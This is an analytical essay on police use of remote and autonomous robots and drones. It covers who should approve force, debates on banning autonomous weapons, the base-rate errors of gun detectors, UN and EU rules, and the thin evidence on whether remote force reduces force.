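The chief's 85 seconds would be disastrous in either emergency but wouldn't matter if the man were sitting on his sofa with the gun beside him. When police plan to use gas in a quiet siege, they have time to get a senior person's approval and perhaps a second opinion. They don't have that time when people are being shot, so a rule that requires the same approver in both cases will be too slow for a shooting or too lax for a siege.

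Police took 77 minutes to confront the gunman at the school in Uvalde, Texas, and the US attorney general said that a quicker response would have meant fewer deaths (Blad, 2024, *‘Cascade of Failures’ in Response to Uvalde School Shooting, Investigation Finds*). The Justice Department found that police officials there "demonstrated no urgency" (Campus Safety, 2024, *DOJ*). The delay shows how dangerous it is for armed officers to wait for somebody else to take charge. No approval rule for weapons caused it, but a badly written lockout could give officers another reason to wait.

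### How approval fails

The supervisor may approve every request because he trusts the operator, the requests sound urgent, and refusing feels like leaving a colleague in trouble. Logging refusals would help reviewers notice this, although a supervisor who never refuses might just work with careful operators. Reviewers would have to watch some of the videos to find out.

An approver may also know too little about the scene. In 2021, Medaria Arradondo, then chief of the Minneapolis police, said that he would decide on tear gas using "real-time information" from people at the scene, the Star Tribune reported. That is sensible, but his judgement would depend on what they told him. Live video doesn't fully solve this, because a chief looking through the robot's camera might see an armed man in a hallway but not know that an officer on the stairs has just heard a woman's voice. Before approving,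 the chief should ask the operator what the camera can't show and ask someone with a different view of the scene whether they agree.

Distance also makes stale approvals more likely. In the table, the chief has seen the video by the 68th second and then takes 15 seconds to consult a lawyer and decide. If the man drops his gun in that time, the approval is out of date before it reaches the operator.

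The last danger is that so many people take part in a decision that nobody is responsible for it. On 22 July 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, at Stockwell Underground station because they mistook him for a suicide bomber. *Stockwell Shooting Report Jean Charles De Menezes Part 1* (2007), by the police complaints watchdog, the IPCC, records that a jury convicted the police force in 2007 of breaking health and safety law but said it attached no personal culpability to Cressida Dick, who had led the operation. *Stockwell 1* (2007), the IPCC's list of recommendations, warned that the roles of three kinds of commander could still be confused, even though Dick had made it clear that she was in charge.

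The jury may well have been right about Dick, since a badly organised operation can lead careful people into a fatal mistake. But it is a bad result to plan for, because with a robot the operator can say the supervisor approved, the supervisor can say he relied on the operator's description, and the chief can say both were closer to the events.

A good reply to this worry, which Isaacs and colleagues also raise, is that several calm people may judge better than one frightened officer. This reply is strongest when the people involved know different things. A negotiator who has talked to the man for two hours and an officer who can see his window can each correct the operator. Three officers add very little if they all watch the same video and wait for the most senior to speak.

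Anyone at a siege should be able to object to the use of force, but only one person should be able to approve it, and everyone should know who that is before the robot goes in. This gives police most of the benefit of several people's judgment while keeping responsibility clear. The operator remains responsible for pulling the trigger. If she and the approver disagree about whether the suspect is still dangerous, the weapon should stay locked unless someone's life is in immediate danger.

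## Whether a robot may decide on force by itself

No police force is known to let a robot decide by itself to use force on a person. But software already performs some of the steps that lead to that decision, and most international efforts to restrict autonomous weapons concern armies, not police.

### The steps in a use of force

When the operator at the flat sprays the gunman, she goes through seven steps, probably without thinking of them as separate. Software could take over any of these steps, and police can already buy software that does some of them.

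| Step | What the operator asks herself | What software can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is somebody there? | Pick out people on video, including by their heat |
| Identify | Who is he, and what is he holding? | Match faces and number plates, and look for guns |
| Judge the threat | Is he about to hurt someone? | Flag behaviour that looks aggressive, in a few products |
| Choose the force | Should I talk, wait or spray? | Nothing that police are known to use |
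| Aim | Is the nozzle pointing at him? | Keep a camera on a moving person |
| Fire | Do I press the trigger? | Nothing that police are known to use |
| Stop | Has he given up? | Halt the robot or fly it home when the signal drops |

Isaacs and colleagues describe Chinese patrol robots that compare faces with a database of suspects, and South Korean ones designed to detect aggressive behaviour. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) reports that governments and companies also market software that they claim can find weapons in video. Much of this rests on sellers' claims, and software that flags a raised arm may mistake a dance for a fight.

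Many camera drones can follow a person once the pilot has picked him out, and the same tracking could keep a Taser pointed at him. Israel's army has probably come closer to this than any police force. In 2022 it set up turrets in the West Bank that use AI to track people and can shoot tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, though soldiers still decide when to fire and do so remotely.

The law on police force is mostly about judging the threat and choosing the force, and people still do both. But software can influence them before they decide. If it labels an object in a man's hand "gun", the operator may stop wondering whether it is a television remote. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement.

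Stopping the spray is the safest step to automate. If the software stops it wrongly, the operator can usually start it again, but nobody can undo a burst that should not have started. A hostage could still die because of a wrong stop, so the operator needs a quick way to override it.

### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands the situation and decides on each use of force. Human Rights Watch breaks this into requirements that a police department could check. The operator has to understand how the machine works, and the machine has to behave predictably and let her intervene. Its task also needs limits on place, time and types of target.

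A stop button alone doesn't give an operator control over a robot's use of force. Suppose the robot picks out a man, aims, and warns the operator that it will spray him in three seconds unless she cancels. If she is listening to a negotiator during those three seconds, the robot will spray the man without anyone having decided to. In a 2016 report on protests, the UN experts Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns wrote that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", a standard that would rule this out.

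Having a person write the instructions beforehand also isn't enough. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), defines such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening in those tasks. The definition still covers a weapon if a person set the target's description, or if someone uses it only to injure.

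By that reasoning, a robot programmed to spray anyone who comes to the door holding a gun would be autonomous, even though an officer chose the rule. The rule has the same flaw as approving force in advance, and nobody would be left to notice if the person wanted to hand the gun over.

### Who wants a ban

Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings until 2016, thought that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in policing. He considered the objections even stronger there than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public and the rules on police use of force require an officer to judge what a particular person is about to do. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter because of which side he is on.

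Heyns accepted some automation. He thought machines could extend what people can do as long as people kept meaningful control, and that officers who gained better control this way should meet higher standards. Heyns (2017) also suggested dropping "lethal" from the usual term "lethal autonomous weapons", because police versions might carry milder weapons and still raise the same problem.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapons, in peacetime as well as war: those that work without meaningful human control and those that target people. The second ban matters most for police, because it would outlaw a robot that used its sensors to choose which people to spray, even if a supervisor watched it carefully. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar recommendation in 2021, to ban autonomous weapons that target people and strictly limit the rest,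 though its proposals were about war.

Isaacs and colleagues call lethal autonomous weapons for police a "non-starter" for practical reasons. The machines might malfunction and kill innocent people, and American police already escape responsibility too often. Both reasons are good today, but more reliable machines and better laws would weaken them, so anyone who wants a permanent ban also needs another argument.

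A robot that follows the man and keeps the nozzle on him while the operator decides whether to fire would meet Kiai and Heyns's standard. If the software had also picked him out, the robot would be harder to reconcile with a ban on targeting people. The operator's decision is a much weaker check if she considers only people the software has already marked.

### Whether a machine without fear would wait longer

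Almost no one seems to argue outright that police robots should choose whom to hurt. The nearest argument, which Isaacs and colleagues attribute to the legal scholar Ric Simmons and others, is that fear and stress impair an officer's judgement when she decides in person, and that police could use force more judiciously from a distance. In a related argument about war, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has said that a robot can hold its fire until it is surer of its target because it doesn't need to protect itself.

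A robot can wait without being in danger, which is a good reason to keep officers away from the door. It is a much weaker reason to let the robot decide on force by itself, because an operator in a van isn't in danger either. She can wait too, and a colleague can take over when she gets tired.

Autonomy adds speed. Software might use the spray in one second, while the operator acting alone needed six. The difference could save a life if a gunman came round a corner already shooting. But the robot would also have sprayed the neighbour with the phone sooner than the operator did, unless its software could tell a phone from a gun in a dark hallway.

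Somebody decides how sure the software must be before a robot fires, so a machine is not inherently patient. A police chief who has just lost an officer could lower that threshold for every robot in the city in an afternoon, whereas making a whole police force quicker to shoot would normally take much longer. The same setting could make every robot more cautious, so a legislature that allowed autonomous force would itself need to control the threshold.

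### A detector that is right 99% of the time

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose police fly a drone over a festival with 10,000 people, five of whom are carrying guns. The software is right 99% of the time about both armed and unarmed people.

It will probably flag all five armed people. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,995, which is about 100 people. So there will be about 105 alarms, of which about five are correct. The chance that a flagged person is really armed is:

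(0.99 × 5) ÷ (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,995) ≈ 4.7%

If the drone used pepper spray on everyone it flagged, it would spray about 20 unarmed people for each armed one. For even half the alarms to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one unarmed person in 2,000. The five armed people might not be threatening anyone, either. In much of the United States, some of them might be carrying legally, and one might be an off-duty officer.

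A second check helps greatly if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. An equally accurate detector of this kind would reduce the 105 alarms to about six, five of them correct. But two similar programs are likely to make the same mistakes, such as identifying an umbrella as a rifle. A person looking at the picture is more likely to catch such a mistake, which is one of the best practical reasons for keeping a person in the decision.

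Even when a human reviewer catches a machine's mistake, the correction has to reach the people with the weapons. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps. Human reviewers saw no gun, but the principal missed their message, and police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old.

Wrong alarms might also be more common for some groups than for others. Human Rights Watch cites a 2018 test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. The programs were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but about darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time in one program and more than 34% in the other two. Newer software is probably better, but the test still shows why a police force should ask for error rates for different groups, since a good average can hide a bad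 rate for some of them.

If police at a siege know that one of the two people in a flat has a gun, the same detector will be right about 99% of the time when it flags someone. The base-rate problem is therefore a strong argument against robots that scan crowds and use force on whoever they flag, but a weak one against using a detector at a barricaded gunman's door. Police there mostly know who is armed, but they need to know what he is going to do.

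### Toy guns and intentions

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of how a robot could misjudge a threat. People are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A bystander calls the police about trespassers, and an officer sends a drone in first. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle and fires its Taser at her.

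The software could have been right about almost everything it could measure, including that a woman fired something shaped like a rifle at someone. Its mistake was about what the two of them were doing. Colledanchise acknowledges that an officer might make the same mistake. But the officer might also remember that the call was only about trespassing, notice that the man was laughing, or shout before firing. The drone operator in Chula Vista who saw that a reported gun was a lighter had time to look again because no weapon was about to fire.

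Human Rights Watch doubts that software could ever read people as well as an officer can, because it may misread tone of voice or facial expressions and can't relate to anyone as a fellow human. It also thinks a machine is unlikely, at present, to be able to talk someone out of a standoff as a person could. This second claim already looks less certain, since AI systems can now hold a fluent spoken conversation. AI is improving so fast that it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on what it can't do now.

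A more lasting difficulty is that nobody can properly test a machine's judgement of whether a threat is imminent. Researchers can test a gun detector by checking afterwards whether each object was a gun, but to test a judgement of imminence they would need to know whether each man police shot would have fired if the officers had waited, and usually nobody knows. Police records show what officers believed and did, so software trained on them would learn to imitate officers, including frightened ones, and a high score would mean only that the software agreed with them. Researchers could learn something from videos in which nobody intervened, but those are likely to show less threatening cases.

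People may also behave differently in front of a machine. Human Rights Watch points out that someone facing a robot might show fear or anxiety that the software classifies as a threat. It also warns about people with disabilities, whose movements may differ from those the software predicts. A cane held close to the body can look like a gun. In one test the organization describes, a model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would go forwards. With more data, the model made the same mistake with more confidence.

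Under California's test for an imminent threat, software could help judge a person's ability and opportunity to do harm by detecting a gun and working out whether anyone is in the line of fire. The third part of the test, apparent intent, is the hardest to automate and to check.

### Dignity and mercy

Human Rights Watch argues that letting a machine kill people would be wrong even if it never made a mistake. It says that a killer can respect a person's worth only by understanding the value of a life, which software can't do, and that the machine reduces the person to data such as heat or shape. Heyns similarly objected to people becoming casualties of calculations by "an unthinking entity".

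*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) examines criticisms of this argument. Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons can offend dignity, but so can other weapons, and she advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. That seems right. Dallas police deliberately decided to kill Micah Johnson with a bomb, and it isn't obvious that their deliberation made his death more dignified. If a machine hurt fewer people by mistake than a frightened officer would, the people it spared would have good reason to prefer it.

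Some writers would keep people in charge even if machines followed the rules well. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter published by Leiden University, accepts that autonomous weapons may be able to follow the rules of battle but would leave decisions between conflicting values to people. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than soldiers do.

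The law on force generally allows police officers to shoot in certain circumstances but does not require them to. Officers who are entitled to fire sometimes don't, perhaps because the suspect is crying or looks about fifteen. A robot that used force whenever the law allowed it would act legally but hurt people whom officers now spare. Its designers could build in some restraint, but they would have to anticipate the reasons for mercy.

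### Who would be responsible

If a robot chose to spray the neighbour and nobody had intended or expected it, it would be hard to punish anyone, and punishing the robot would be pointless. Under the UN's Basic Principles, a senior officer is responsible for unlawful force by her subordinates if she knew or should have known about it and didn't do all she could to stop it. Human Rights Watch argues that this rule doesn't work for a machine whose behaviour she couldn't predict.

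This argument is strong for criminal punishment but weaker for other kinds of responsibility. People bought the robot and switched it on, and a legislature could make the police chief answerable for whatever it did, much as dog owners in many places have to pay for bites even if they were careful. But it would be unfair to jail an officer for something she couldn't have foreseen, and a city that only pays compensation may have little reason to change how its police use robots.

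In the United States, the courts could widen the gap by granting officials qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Isaacs and colleagues expect that the novelty of autonomous weapons would help officials claim this immunity.

GGE on LAWS says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The principle is sensible, but a department still has to name someone responsible before the robot goes in. Under the lockout described earlier, a supervisor signs for each burst of spray and can be questioned about it. With autonomous force, a department could at best have someone sign for the whole deployment, and that person would be accepting responsibility for decisions that had not yet been made.

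### What the UN talks cover

The main international talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting to negotiate actual rules, but the talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result.

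Even a strong agreement might not have applied to the police. The talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty about war. Countries extended it to civil wars in 2001 but left out riots and isolated violence, the situations in which police use most of their force. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems doesn't mention law enforcement, and one of its measures would restrict the weapons' targets to "military objects", which police do not target.

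The experts adopted a final version on 4 September 2026. Their chair described its requirement of human control as a way to ensure compliance with law "applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that month. The December draft had referred to international law in general and the law of war in particular. If the chair's summary matches the final wording, the experts narrowed the one passage that might have helped with policing. Turkey also stated its understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

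Haiti could be an exception because the fighting with the gangs there may count as an armed conflict. In that case, rules made in Geneva could apply to the task force's drones if they were ever made autonomous.

Rules that countries agree on for their armies may not extend to their police. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on their own citizens. Countries could likewise ban autonomous weapons in war but allow police to use them. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* stresses that the law of war would never be the only law governing these weapons, and often not the main one. Heyns had warned years earlier that their use in policing would go unaddressed unless the UN's Human Rights Council took it up.

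### Human rights bodies and the EU AI Act

The UN's Human Rights Committee has gone further than the Geneva talks. In General Comment 37, from 2020, it wrote that fully autonomous weapons able to use lethal force on participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". This covers only lethal force and only gatherings such as protests, and the robot at the flat meets neither condition. For other situations, the committee advised in General Comment 36 against putting autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life. Both comments carry weight as interpretations of a treaty, but a police officer can't be prosecuted for breaking them.

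Regional bodies have addressed the subject only briefly. In a 2015 passage about armed conflict, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights requires authorities to "spare no effort" to tell violent protesters from peaceful ones. Spraying a whole crowd because a few people were throwing bottles would fail that test, whether a robot or an officer did it. No regional court seems to have ruled on an autonomous weapon.

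The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to ordinary policing but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It has no specific rule on robots that use force. Its restrictions depend on how the robot picks its target.

Police may use a robot's real-time face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent threat to life, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. They also can't base a decision with adverse legal effects on a match alone, so presumably they can't use force, such as pepper spray, on that basis either.

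If the software infers someone's intentions from their face or movements, the Act classes it as emotion recognition and treats it as high-risk, so a person must be able to oversee and override it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. A detector that only looks for guns, the kind that would flag about 100 unarmed people at the festival, seems to fall outside both sets of restrictions, unless other product-safety rules cover it.

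American police have even fewer rules on this. New York's policy rules out autonomous force by requiring an operator to keep continuous control of the robot, and the Massachusetts bill would rule it out by banning the weapons. North Dakota's law limits which weapons a police drone may carry, but that alone wouldn't stop police from letting a drone with a Taser choose its own targets.

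## Whether remote force means less force or more

It is still unclear whether police use less force when they act through a robot. There are good reasons to expect either less force or more, and research so far has mostly measured other things, such as how quickly a drone arrives.

### Why it could go either way

The main arguments that robots reduce force are that an operator can wait because she has no reason to fear for her own life, and that a robot can get close enough to use a Taser. Drones may also prevent some encounters. Isaacs and colleagues point out that any police visit can lead to force, so a drone removes that risk when it shows that no officer is needed.

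Operating robots remotely could lead police to use more force. Isaacs and colleagues warn that operators may be readier to hurt someone they see on a screen than someone standing in front of them. A commander who would hesitate to send officers through a door may also be willing to send a robot, because the robot can be repaired. Critics of military drones similarly argue that leaders who can strike without risking troops will be too willing to go to war. According to *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, such arguments have rested largely on anecdotes, a few opinion polls and theory. Police may also start using robots bought for emergencies on ordinary calls, where they would otherwise have used no force.

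Both sides could be right, because a robot could make officers less likely to use force at each siege but lead them to use it more often overall. Suppose a police department handles 100 sieges a year and uses force at 20 of them. After it buys an armed robot, it uses force at only 15% of sieges. But the robot also makes surrounding a house easier and safer, so the department now treats 150 calls a year as sieges and uses force at 22 or 23 of them.

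### A simulated school shooting

The most detailed experiment tested whether a robot could slow down a gunman. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, asked 150 men from a university to play a school shooter. Their average age was 23.5, and the study excluded women because nearly all school shooters are male. Each man sat in a swivel chair with a headset and moved through a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a massacre. He had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as he could. Most of the simulated people hid when they noticed the danger, and the rest ran.

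Software steered two unarmed robots, one on each floor. An "aggressive" robot predicted where the shooter would be in five seconds and raced there, while a "passive" one followed him five metres behind. Some robots had no other way to distract him, some had flashing lights and a siren, and some also released a puff of smoke every second.

| Robot | Average victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
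| None | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive, nothing else | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

Smoke seems to account for most of the reduction in victims. When McClurg added it to an aggressive robot with lights and a siren, the number of victims fell by 36%. The aggressive approach led to fewer victims than the passive one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all four versions, the robots reduced the number of victims by about a quarter, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after McClurg corrected for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.057). The 47% reduction easily met that standard, but it comes from the best of the four versions.

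The comparison group is also a problem. McClurg says in one passage that the 30 men who faced no robot were part of this experiment, and in another that they came from an earlier study. If they came from the earlier study, the men weren't randomly assigned to face a robot or not, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

The simulated robots were better than real ones would be. They always knew where the shooter was, because McClurg assumed that the school's cameras could track him, and they never misread a sensor or reacted late. A real shooter might destroy the robot or learn to ignore it. Smoke might also slow children trying to escape, a possibility McClurg wants to study next. The participants were only playing the role of shooter, although an earlier study found that role-players resembled real school shooters in how many shots they fired, how accurately they shot and how many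 people they hit.

The experiment gives reason to hope that a robot can protect people without hurting anyone. But no police took part, so it can't show whether officers with a robot would use less force. It also didn't test pepper spray or ramming, which the drones in Florida's schools rely on.

### Five months with a tactical team

*Assessment of Man-portable Robots for Law Enforcement Agencies* (Lundberg and Christensen, 2007) describes a trial in which one of Stockholm's eight tactical police teams kept a small tracked robot from December 2006 to May 2007. The team took it only on missions with at least five officers, so it was available about a tenth of the time. They used it on one live mission, to watch a suspected bomb on a staircase, and no suspect encountered it during the trial.

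The results are therefore mostly the opinions of the two officers who operated it. They thought it would be most useful in negotiations, where it could carry a telephone or cigarettes to a suspect and let police see what state he was in. They couldn't try this because the robot had no two-way audio. McClurg presents the robot's suitability for hostage negotiation as a conclusion of the trial, but it was only the officers' untested suggestion.

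The interviews raise a doubt about the argument that remote force leads to less force, which assumes that officers use force largely because they are afraid. The two officers said that their own safety didn't limit them much and their commanders' restrictions limited them more. Lundberg and Christensen suspected that this was partly the bravado of a tactical unit. But if what the officers said is true, removing the danger would change such officers' behaviour less than that of a patrol officer who meets a gunman by surprise.

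The operators had no interest in a lethal robot because of the limits on police violence, and they worried that a suspect might seize any tear gas it carried. The team also tested a painfully loud siren on the robot in a mock hostage-taking, but the officer playing the hostage-taker still managed to shoot at the police.

Soldiers who tried the same model were much keener to arm it. Lundberg's doctoral thesis, *Assessment and Evaluation of Man-portable Robots for High-Risk Professions in Urban Settings*, reports that the robot kept them out of danger and let them use their weapons less. Supporters of police robots would like to see this result, but the soldiers were on training exercises and faced no real threat to their lives.

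### Drones at ordinary calls

The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) reported that by 8 May its drones had flown over 25,000 missions and reached the scene first on 17,170 of them, in 97 seconds on average. That average leaves out every flight on which officers got there first. Government Technology offers a fairer comparison, reporting that drones took about 3.5 minutes to reach urgent calls in 2024, while patrol cars took nearly 8. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) reported a smaller gap across 911 calls in general, with drones taking four to five minutes and patrol cars six to nine.

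On about 18% of missions (4,629), the drone made it unnecessary to send patrol officers. The share was higher at first, as the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) reports 589 such calls among roughly the first 2,500, or about 24%. The drones have probably prevented some force, since officers who aren't sent can't use any. They may not have prevented much, because officers would often have found nothing to do on the calls that a drone's camera can resolve.

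The drones also contributed to 4,138 arrests, about 17% of missions, up from about 13% in the early figures. Police who arrive sooner and know where to look will catch more people, and some of those people will resist. So the drones could reduce force at some calls and increase it at others. The department's announcement doesn't count uses of force or injuries, so readers can't tell which effect is larger.

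Instead, the department cites a 2019 call about a reported gun that turned out to be a lighter. The drone was overhead within about 90 seconds, and the operator saw the man light a cigarette before any officer approached him. The department says this information potentially saved his life, and it may be right, since officers who expect a gun are more likely to see one. But they might also have recognised the lighter themselves. It is disappointing that, after seven years and thousands more flights, this one call is still the best public evidence on force. The department adds that officers have been able to hold back "in many cases" because of the drone's video, but doesn't say how many.

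The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes what it calls the first randomised trial of these drones. The criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer, ran the trial with police in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. Over 652 deployments, the drones typically arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. Pilots decided that nobody needed to attend in 19.5% of deployments, close to Chula Vista's figure. Response times also improved on calls without a drone, presumably because officers had more time for them.

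Mourtgos suggests that better information could help officers arrest an armed robber without a fight, but this trial didn't measure force. He left that to a second study with a large city's police, and expected to publish it in the summer of 2026. Its findings on force do not seem to be public yet.

San Francisco's police planned their own trial for May to August 2026. Under the design registered in advance in *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), pilots would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone to a call. The police chose to measure how long calls took, how they ended and whether officers were safer. They did not include the use of force, although recording it would have taken very little extra work because officers would be attending the comparison calls anyway.

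CLJC, a legal research centre, reviewed the evidence for Berkeley's police oversight board and advised the city against buying such drones. It found support for faster responses but only anecdotes about de-escalation and force, which is still a fair summary of the public evidence.

The same programmes show how quickly police find everyday uses for a new tool. More than half of Chula Vista's early flights went to disturbances and psychological evaluations, and San Francisco designed its trial for lower-priority calls. The prediction that robots will spread to ordinary police work has already come true for cameras, but not for weapons in the United States, where police have used an armed robot to kill only once and Axon's Taser drone is still on hold. Camera drones are weak evidence that weapons would spread in the same way, because a police chief risks much less criticism for flying a camera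 over a noisy party than for sending a Taser.

### What distance does to the person at the controls

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues used ladybirds to test whether people kill more readily from a distance. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), from Rutchick's university, describes how more than 330 students used a remote control to run a conveyor belt that appeared to carry the insects into a grinder. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died. Some students were in the same room as the machine, while others watched it over Skype and believed it was elsewhere in California or across the country in Virginia. Everyone had to kill at least two insects and could then kill as many more as they liked.

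The students who worked remotely killed more. It made little difference whether they thought the machine was in California or Virginia, which suggests that the effect comes from being out of the room rather than from distance. If so, an operator in a van outside the flat could feel almost as detached as one in another city.

Killing a person is very different from killing an insect, as Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* points out. The main reason to expect remote officers to be gentler is that they are less afraid than they would be in the room with a gunman. The experiment didn't test this, because even students in the room with the ladybirds had nothing to fear from them. It therefore supports the idea that distance weakens people's reluctance to kill, but it can't show whether that outweighs the benefit of being less afraid.

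An experiment on decisions about people had a less clear result. In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) asked participants to advise a woman, secretly an actor, on her medical treatment, either across a table or by video. One choice was between a painful treatment that would almost certainly work and a painless one that might not. Overall, talking by video rather than in person made no significant difference to their advice.

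Among participants who defined themselves mainly through their relationships with others, 91% recommended the painful treatment by video, compared with 44% in person. The rest mostly recommended it either way. This could mean that a screen hides emotional cues that some people rely on. But the researchers had dropped 28 of their 74 participants, mostly for suspecting the actor or failing an attention check, so each of these percentages describes only about ten people. Recommending a painful cure also isn't cruel. People who talked by video reported putting more effort into assessing the woman's situation, which slightly favours the view that distance helps people think.

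Supporters of the screen argument also cite military drone crews. Isaacs and colleagues quote one pilot who compared the job to a video game and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty". The remark is disturbing, but it is one person's description of his work and doesn't show that he killed anyone a soldier on the ground would have spared.

Some of the military experience probably carries over to policing. Like a military crew, a police operator sees a person through a camera, is safe herself and may share the decision with others, so that each feels less responsible for it. But she can usually speak to the person through a loudspeaker, and her task is to arrest him. Military crews often attack people they never intended to capture, with weapons that leave no chance to surrender. Haiti's task force has worked much more like a military drone unit than like the police in Lubbock. Its death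 toll shows what can happen when a government sets out to kill people with drones, but not how much of the killing was due to the pilots' distance.

Remote operators may also rely more on software, since they have less other information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people trusted a robot's advice in simulated decisions to kill. People trusted the robot as much on a screen as in the room, so a department can't assume that its officers would be more sceptical of a machine standing next to them.

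### Whether people do what a robot tells them

How much force police use also depends on how the suspect reacts. If he ignores a robot's order to come out, officers may conclude that he is refusing and use gas. The Stockholm operators didn't know whether a robot would frighten a suspect, make him more aggressive or have no effect on him.

Laboratory studies that McClurg reviews give some reason for concern that people will obey robots less readily than humans. In one, people doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot was in charge than when a human was. In another, people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. Other researchers found that people obeyed a robot security guard more when it seemed more human, but studies of whether a robot's apparent authority matters have had conflicting results. None of these people was facing arrest, and a gunman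 who knows that armed officers are behind the robot has a much stronger reason to obey it.

Public attitudes suggest that compliance with police robots may vary between groups. Zhu and colleagues describe largely negative reactions in several American communities, where residents feared the robots and sometimes couldn't get the police to explain their purpose. They also cite a study in which women tended to be less receptive than men to the idea of patrol robots. In *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, Marcu, Lin and colleagues note that it is unclear how much say affected communities have had in designing and deploying security robots. Surveys of attitudes don't show whether people would obey a robot in person, so researchers would need to test that separately.

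### Knightscope's figures for Huntington Park

The most impressive numbers come from Knightscope, a company that sells robots. It claims that after police in Huntington Park, California, began using its K5 patrol robot, crime reports fell by 46%, calls for service by 10% and citations by 68%, while arrests rose by 27%.

Isaacs and colleagues rightly advise readers to take these figures "with a large grain of salt". It is hard to see how one slow-moving robot could nearly halve crime reports. Crime also rises and falls for many other reasons, so the figures mean little unless compared with those from a similar area that had no robot. The city's police chief admitted that the K5 had led to few arrests, though it had helped to investigate people who tipped it over or vandalised it.

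None of these figures would measure force even if they were all accurate. Fewer calls might mean fewer confrontations, but 27% more arrests could easily mean more confrontations.

### The comparison that would answer the question

To find out whether robots reduce force, researchers need to compare uses of force, injuries and deaths in similar incidents with and without robots. Comparing police departments that own robots with those that don't would be misleading. According to Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025), concern about excessive force after George Floyd's murder is one reason police are buying drones. A department that buys them for this reason is probably also retraining its officers, so researchers could attribute to the drones a reduction in force that the training caused.

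Flipping a coin on each call to decide whether to use the robot, as San Francisco planned, avoids this problem. It works for minor calls, but few commanders would leave a robot unused during a siege because of a coin flip. In the Stockholm trial, only one team had the robot, so the duty rota largely decided whether it was available. A city with one robot crew could likewise compare sieges that begin on that crew's shifts with sieges on other, similar shifts. The comparison should include every siege on the crew's shifts, even those where the robot wasn't used, because commanders might send it only to the easier ones, which would make it look better than it is.

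Researchers would need many incidents to tell whether robots change how often officers use force. If officers normally use force at 20% of sieges and a robot reduces this to 15%, researchers would need about 900 sieges with a robot available and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Stockholm's whole tactical unit carried out about 300 high-risk missions in 2006. At that rate it would need six years to reach 1,800, and many departments would have to pool their records.

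Force is rarer at ordinary calls, so a study of them needs a larger sample. If officers used force at 1% of calls and drones halved that, researchers would need about 4,700 calls in each group to detect the difference. Montgomery County's 652 deployments would have been far too few. San Francisco expected about 2,500 suitable calls a month, so a similar trial could fill both groups in about four months, although force may be even rarer at the minor calls San Francisco chose.

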